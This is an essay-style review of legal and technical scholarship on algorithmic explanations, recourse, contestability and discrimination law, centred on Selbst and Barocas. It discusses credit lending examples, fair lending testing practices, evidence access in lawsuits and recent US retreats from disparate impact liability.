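Berk Ustun and colleagues work on recourse, a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by her own actions. They point out that counterfactual methods won't reliably give usable advice unless someone designs them to, for instance by ruling out changes nobody can make. Barocas and colleagues reply that a lender then has to know what each applicant can do and how hard it would be for her. The lender could learn this, and so respect her autonomy, by collecting information about her health, family and plans, but that would invade her privacy.

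Offering more options also reveals more of the model. In the example, anyone who knows that the lender uses a simple weighted sum can work out from the two options that $10,000 is worth two years, and so reconstruct the rule. Lenders that want to protect trade secrets will therefore limit what they disclose, and choosing what to disclose gives them power. A lender could direct people towards the interest rate that earns it the most. Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to give explanations in the applicant's best interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

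The nearest change that would have led to approval can even hide what mattered most. A bankruptcy may have taken away most of an applicant's points, while a small raise would have been enough for approval. If the lender mentions only the raise, she never learns that the bankruptcy hurt her score. Barocas and colleagues are especially worried that a decision could depend largely on race while the explanation points to something the applicant can control.

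### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black-box models and build interpretable ones instead. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, also prefer interpretable models, and they doubt that the law should require the usual explanations of black-box ones. They argue that these explanations are poor guides to action because the same decision can have several. The explanations are also a bad basis for blame, because they are produced after the fact and may not give the actual reasons for a decision. Babic and Cohen accept that an interpretable model is sometimes less accurate, but they would rather make that tradeoff openly.

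The lender example supports the complaint that explanations aren't unique, since the explanation involving a raise and the one involving a wait are equally correct. The complaint that explanations may not give the actual reasons for a decision seems stronger against tools that approximate one model with another. A counterfactual that the lender calculates from its own rule is at least true of that rule.

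Interpretable models solve the problem of inscrutability, but they can still be nonintuitive. Selbst and Barocas note that when Rudin, Ustun and Jiaming Zeng built simple models to predict reoffending, they started with variables that had an intuitive connection to it. With less intuitive variables, the same method could produce a model that is easy to read but makes no sense. An applicant can read the lender's one-line rule without learning why a year in a job should count as much as $5,000 of income.

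### Contesting a decision

Some applicants think their refusal was a mistake, so they don't want advice for next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König examined whether explanations combined with intuition can help them in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026), and traced the idea to Selbst and Barocas. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. That defies common sense, and if common sense is right, the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case. But the model may be wrong about people who ask for larger loans and right about her. Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. If a tiny change would have reversed the decision, she can complain that the lender approves people almost identical to her, but the lender's mistake may have been approving them.

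Freiesleben and colleagues identify three better grounds for overturning a decision:

- Other models with equally good support disagree about her.
- The lender has incorrect information about her.
- The model ignored a fact that would have changed the decision.

They argue that EU law already gives people some rights to this evidence.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also pessimistic, particularly about using counterfactuals to detect errors in data. If the lender recorded three years in the job when the applicant had worked there for five, telling her that she needed two more years would alert her to the error, but telling her that she needed $10,000 more income would give her no reason to check her employment record. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. She could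 then enter her true five years, see an approval, and realise that the lender's file was wrong. Limiting the number of tests should make it harder to reconstruct the model.

Both papers are conceptual and don't establish how often real applicants would succeed. Barocas and colleagues had already called for research on what people do with explanations.

### Explaining the development process

An applicant can't learn from an explanation of one model that equally good models would have approved her, because that requires knowing what else the developer could have built. This fits Selbst and Barocas's 2018 conclusion that developers must explain how a model came about as well as how it works. They want developers to explain their goals and constraints, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how the organisation uses the model.

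Their credit examples show why it matters how lenders use a model. An explanation of the model would be identical in all three cases, although the lenders use its predictions differently. One lender might automatically reject anyone with more than a 50% predicted chance of default. A local credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender might use the same predictions to find people in poor neighbourhoods who will accept an excessive interest rate.

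Selbst and Barocas also imagine a lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and rejects black applicants more often. The example assumes that US credit law covers disparate impact, which they thought very likely in 2018. The lender's engineer can't say why the data predict default, only that they do. Under a rule like Kim's, the lender would lose at that point.

If the team had kept records, the engineer might be able to show that the team had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including the data reduced the racial disparity. Banning the strange variable would then make matters worse for black applicants. Or the engineer might be able to show that more intuitive variables worked equally well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas want the court to be able to consider both reasons, though they don't say either should automatically win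 the case, and they find cost harder to judge. They accept that some models will remain impossible to evaluate even with good records.

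## What Selbst asks of law, and what measurement can add

Records of how a team built a model are of little use unless someone can demand them and act on them. For Selbst, accountability means that developers have to justify their design choices to a body that can impose consequences, such as a court or a regulator. Four of his works examine which bodies could hold developers accountable and what would hinder them.

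### Making developers answer for their choices

Lawmakers who require an algorithmic impact assessment want developers to think about possible harms while the design is still easy to change. They also want a record of what the developers decided and why. The idea comes from US environmental law, which has required agencies since 1970 to study a project's effects in advance.

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, points out that the firms the law is trying to regulate would write the assessments themselves. Only they know enough about their systems to write them, so a regulator has to rely on their good faith, even though they want to avoid liability and make a profit. Selbst therefore expects assessments to change few designs in the short term. He has more hope for the records, because policymakers could learn even from patchy ones which design choices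 cause which harms. Outside assessors may not fix the incentives, since they would depend on the industry for work.

Selbst and Barocas (2023), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, turn to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By statute, the commission can treat a practice as unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
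3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The test doesn't require intent, and it isn't limited to employers, lenders or landlords. Most discrimination laws don't cover a consumer product that works worse for one group, such as a voice assistant that often misunderstands people with a particular accent. Nor do they cover a vendor that sells discriminatory software to an employer. Selbst and Barocas argue that the commission could pursue the companies in both cases, using investigative powers that private plaintiffs lack. They recommend the approach it already takes to data security, where it has treated a failure to take reasonable precautions as unfair. A measured gap in error rates would help prove that the voice assistant injures people. The commission would still have to ask whether buyers could have discovered the fault before paying, and what it would have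 cost to fix.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discrimination Injury*, which he presented at Berkeley and at a privacy law conference in 2024, Selbst argues that discrimination law misses vendors because it treats discrimination as something one decision-maker does wrong on one occasion. With hiring software, one company may write the program, another may configure it, and an employer may use it much later. The developer is best able to fix the software but may never have made a decision about any applicant. Selbst would therefore supplement discrimination law with consumer protection and product liability law.

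*Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024), which Selbst wrote with Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, argues that judges should examine the choices inside a machine-learning system instead of treating it as a single sealed object. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a dispute that shows what judges can miss otherwise. It involved FST, a program that estimated how strongly DNA evidence pointed to a suspect. The program's published method didn't reveal that the code left out some of the less informative genetic data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Auditors discovered this only because a court had ordered disclosure of the code.

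Negligence law has a related weakness. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) argues that people injured when a doctor or adviser uses an AI tool will often go uncompensated, because the doctor or adviser could not have foreseen the tool's error. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) warns policymakers not to assume that an AI system works.

### General-purpose models

A credit score has one purpose, so an evaluator knows what to test, can limit the test to how lenders use the score, and can expect a colleague to get the same result. Wang and colleagues, including Selbst, argue that evaluators lose these advantages with general-purpose AI. The same model may tell children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and its behaviour changes with each developer's adjustments and each user's instructions. Anyone who tests the model in isolation falls into the framing trap,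 because the people and institutions around it differ with every use.

Wang and colleagues apply this criticism to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that the answer depends on what users and other companies do with the model, which its developer can't observe in advance.

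Lawmakers who regulate the model itself often resort to something they can count, such as the computing power used to train it. One proposed threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a threshold can catch a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot trained with little computing power. Companies can also work around a technical definition. When the European Union restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

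Wang and colleagues would therefore use such technical proxies only if all of the following hold:

- Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of regulating the technology outweigh the harms.

They accept that the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons may justify rules of this kind, because it may be too late by the time anyone can measure the damage. That weakens their objection to SB 1047, which concerned catastrophes of the same sort. Testing a model alone can't establish that every use of it will be safe, but if the model gives a tester workable instructions for a weapon, the developer learns of that danger before release.

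### Disparities as legal evidence

The best reply from defenders of formal methods is that every institution Selbst wants to rely on needs evidence. A court can't ask an employer to justify a disparity that nobody has measured. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who had helped prove one of the impossibility results, made this case with the economist Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argued that if the law makes firms keep the right records, discrimination is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person, who may not know or admit the reasons for a decision.

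In September 2026, Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* went further and argued that disparate impact law is better suited to algorithms than to people. In 2011 the Supreme Court stopped a huge class action against Walmart because thousands of managers had each used their own judgement, so the plaintiffs couldn't point to one common practice, whereas a screening program is a common practice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued the software company after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform and getting none. In 2025 the court let the case proceed as a collective action and called the screening system a "unified policy".

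An investigator can also rerun a program with one input removed, without understanding how the program works. This kind of test is impossible with a human manager. Kim and Eisler cite researchers who had commercial language models score about 361,000 résumés and found consistent racial and gender disparities from the scores alone. Kim and Eisler conclude that what Selbst and Barocas call inscrutability is no obstacle to proving a disparity.

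They are right about that, but they also expect opacity to hurt the employer by making it hard to explain why the model is necessary for the business. That is doubtful if a correlation with job performance is a sufficient defence, as Barocas and Selbst warned in 2016.

A disparity can also be misleading. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) notes that a group's low approval rate may reflect differences in creditworthiness. Researchers can try to adjust for those differences, but they rarely have all the information the lender used, and an incomplete adjustment can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is.

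Measurement may be most useful in the search for a less discriminatory alternative. In 2016, Barocas and Selbst feared that plaintiffs would have to find the fault in a model themselves. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Black, Koepke and others including Barocas, responded to that difficulty. Many models usually predict an outcome about equally well, so a firm could often use a fairer one with little loss. Black, Koepke and their colleagues want firms that use algorithms in housing, employment and credit to have a duty to search for such models and adopt them, according to *Across the Field*, the research organisation Upturn's summary of its work.

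Benjamin Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas have since studied how to define such a model mathematically. A model that looks fairer on a firm's existing data may not be fairer to new applicants. They concluded that a definition can't be purely quantitative and has to include a standard of reasonableness, so someone still has to judge whether the firm's search was good enough.

### How lenders test for discrimination

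Lending shows what firms do when they are already legally expected to do this work. US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about 50 years. Federal examiners can inspect them without a complaint, whereas the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints.

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations, and sorted about 38 hours of recordings into themes. They didn't interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and some interviewees may have held back or flattered their employers, so the study is better evidence of which kinds of practice exist than of how common they are.

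Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair lending team. The team usually ranks models by risk, looks for inputs that stand in for race, and then compares outcomes across groups for the riskiest models. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have applicants' race on file, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. This method became standard after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), one of the regulators, published a paper on it.

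When the team finds a disparity, it often looks for a less discriminatory model. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the original.

Whether a lender adopts a model with a smaller racial gap in approvals can depend on how much performance it will give up. Suppose its current model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. Removing one input changes the rates to 58% and 49%, a ratio of 0.84, and lowers the model's score for telling defaulters from other borrowers from 0.50 to 0.49. A lender that tolerates a 2% drop in that score can adopt the new model, but one that accepts no loss will keep the old model and tell the regulator that it found no viable alternative.

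Several interviewees had encountered the stricter attitude. One recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance measure as meaningful. Another complained that lenders let an ageing model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Executives make the final decision, and they may choose to take the legal risk.

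Lenders also worry that using race to repair a model would itself count as discrimination, so many keep race data, and even the test results, from the people who build the models. An engineer might be told that a model has to change but not how.

Lenders do most of this work out of fear of examiners, much more than fear of lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". That supports Selbst's view that metrics need an institution behind them. His worries about firms' incentives also hold up. Lenders prepare memos for examiners that justify the disparities they have decided to keep, and one engineer saw a large gap between showing that a firm had searched for a better model and actually wanting to find one. Examinations are confidential, so the public learns little from these records of what Selbst hoped impact assessments would teach it.

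The interviews only partly support his distrust of fixed formulas. Some practitioners wanted the regulator to set a number for how much performance a lender must sacrifice, because the lack of one let colleagues insist on zero. Others had used the same vagueness to try newer and more effective methods that a detailed rule might have prohibited. A minimum standard that left room for better methods might satisfy both groups.

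### Getting hold of the evidence

Lending examiners can ask for a lender's tests, but a rejected applicant usually can't, and may not know that software was involved. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in lawsuits over automated systems: a court won't order disclosure until the plaintiff shows why she needs the material, and she can't show that without seeing it.

They found 24 cases in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, another DNA program, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one refusal, a California court relied on published studies, although the program's developer had produced much of the evidence. A New Jersey court ordered disclosure partly because the defence could point to what auditors had found in FST. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court likewise allowed the use of COMPAS in sentencing even though the defendant couldn't examine how it calculated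 his score. The court considered it sufficient that he could check the information about himself and dispute the result.

Selbst's insistence on looking beyond the model may make another defence easier for companies to use. When two black homeowners sued the insurer State Farm over its handling of claims, the company replied that employees made the final decisions and the software only assisted them. If a court agrees, the plaintiffs may be unable to show the common practice they need for a class action, as happened in the case against Walmart. This defence also limits Kim and Eisler's argument, which works best when the algorithm makes the decision alone. Selbst would presumably want to examine the software and the employees together, but that requires even more evidence from the company.

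Cen and colleagues propose that judges first ask whether the plaintiff needs more access and whether it would help her prove her claim. The judge would then determine the minimum access she needs to reproduce the basic facts of the claim. In a hiring case, that might mean running the employer's system on a sample of applications. She could have more than this minimum if the extra access offered at least as much benefit for the risk it posed to the company. Finally, the company could offer a safer substitute that was equally useful to her. A judge would often have to guess at both the benefit and the risk, since neither side can easily value evidence the plaintiff hasn't seen.

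Kim and Eisler propose three ways to reduce the need for such fights. They want civil rights testers to send made-up applications to automated systems, as testers have long done with landlords. They also want firms to report outcomes by race and sex, and regulators to have a right to audit aggregate results. Testers could start without new discrimination laws, but the other two proposals depend on governments that want the information.

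### The federal retreat

The US government has been moving the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, by Banks, Charles and colleagues, describes what followed. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rule for organisations that receive federal money. In June 2026, three days after rejecting the EEOC's guidelines, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't create disparate impact liability.

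The CFPB had already removed the doctrine from its credit regulation in April 2026, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), a civil rights group that wants the rule withdrawn. Black and colleagues point out that the bureau had ended most examinations for disparate impact even earlier, with a memo announcing that it would no longer pursue bias cases on statistical evidence alone. The examinations that had done the most to make lenders measure disparities therefore depended on a policy that new leadership could reverse.

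This is a serious problem for Selbst's reliance on institutions. It also affects the FTC route, since someone at the commission has to decide to bring a case. Better metrics wouldn't solve it, because a lender can still calculate the same approval ratios but has less reason to do so or to act on them.

In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the part of the Voting Rights Act that deals with discriminatory effects. Banks and colleagues fear that the justices will extend the reasoning to employment and credit. An employer that retrains its screening model to narrow a racial gap might then face a claim that the retraining was itself racial discrimination. The Court hasn't held this, and scholars disagree about whether adjusting a model in this way treats people differently by race.

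Neither the executive order nor the legal opinions bind the courts, which have consistently read the credit statute to cover disparate impact, as Black and colleagues note. Private plaintiffs can still sue, though they face barriers to evidence, which examiners could avoid. Some states also have their own laws. Illinois civil rights law prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Trump's 2025 order also directed agencies to explore whether federal law could override state protections against disparate impact.
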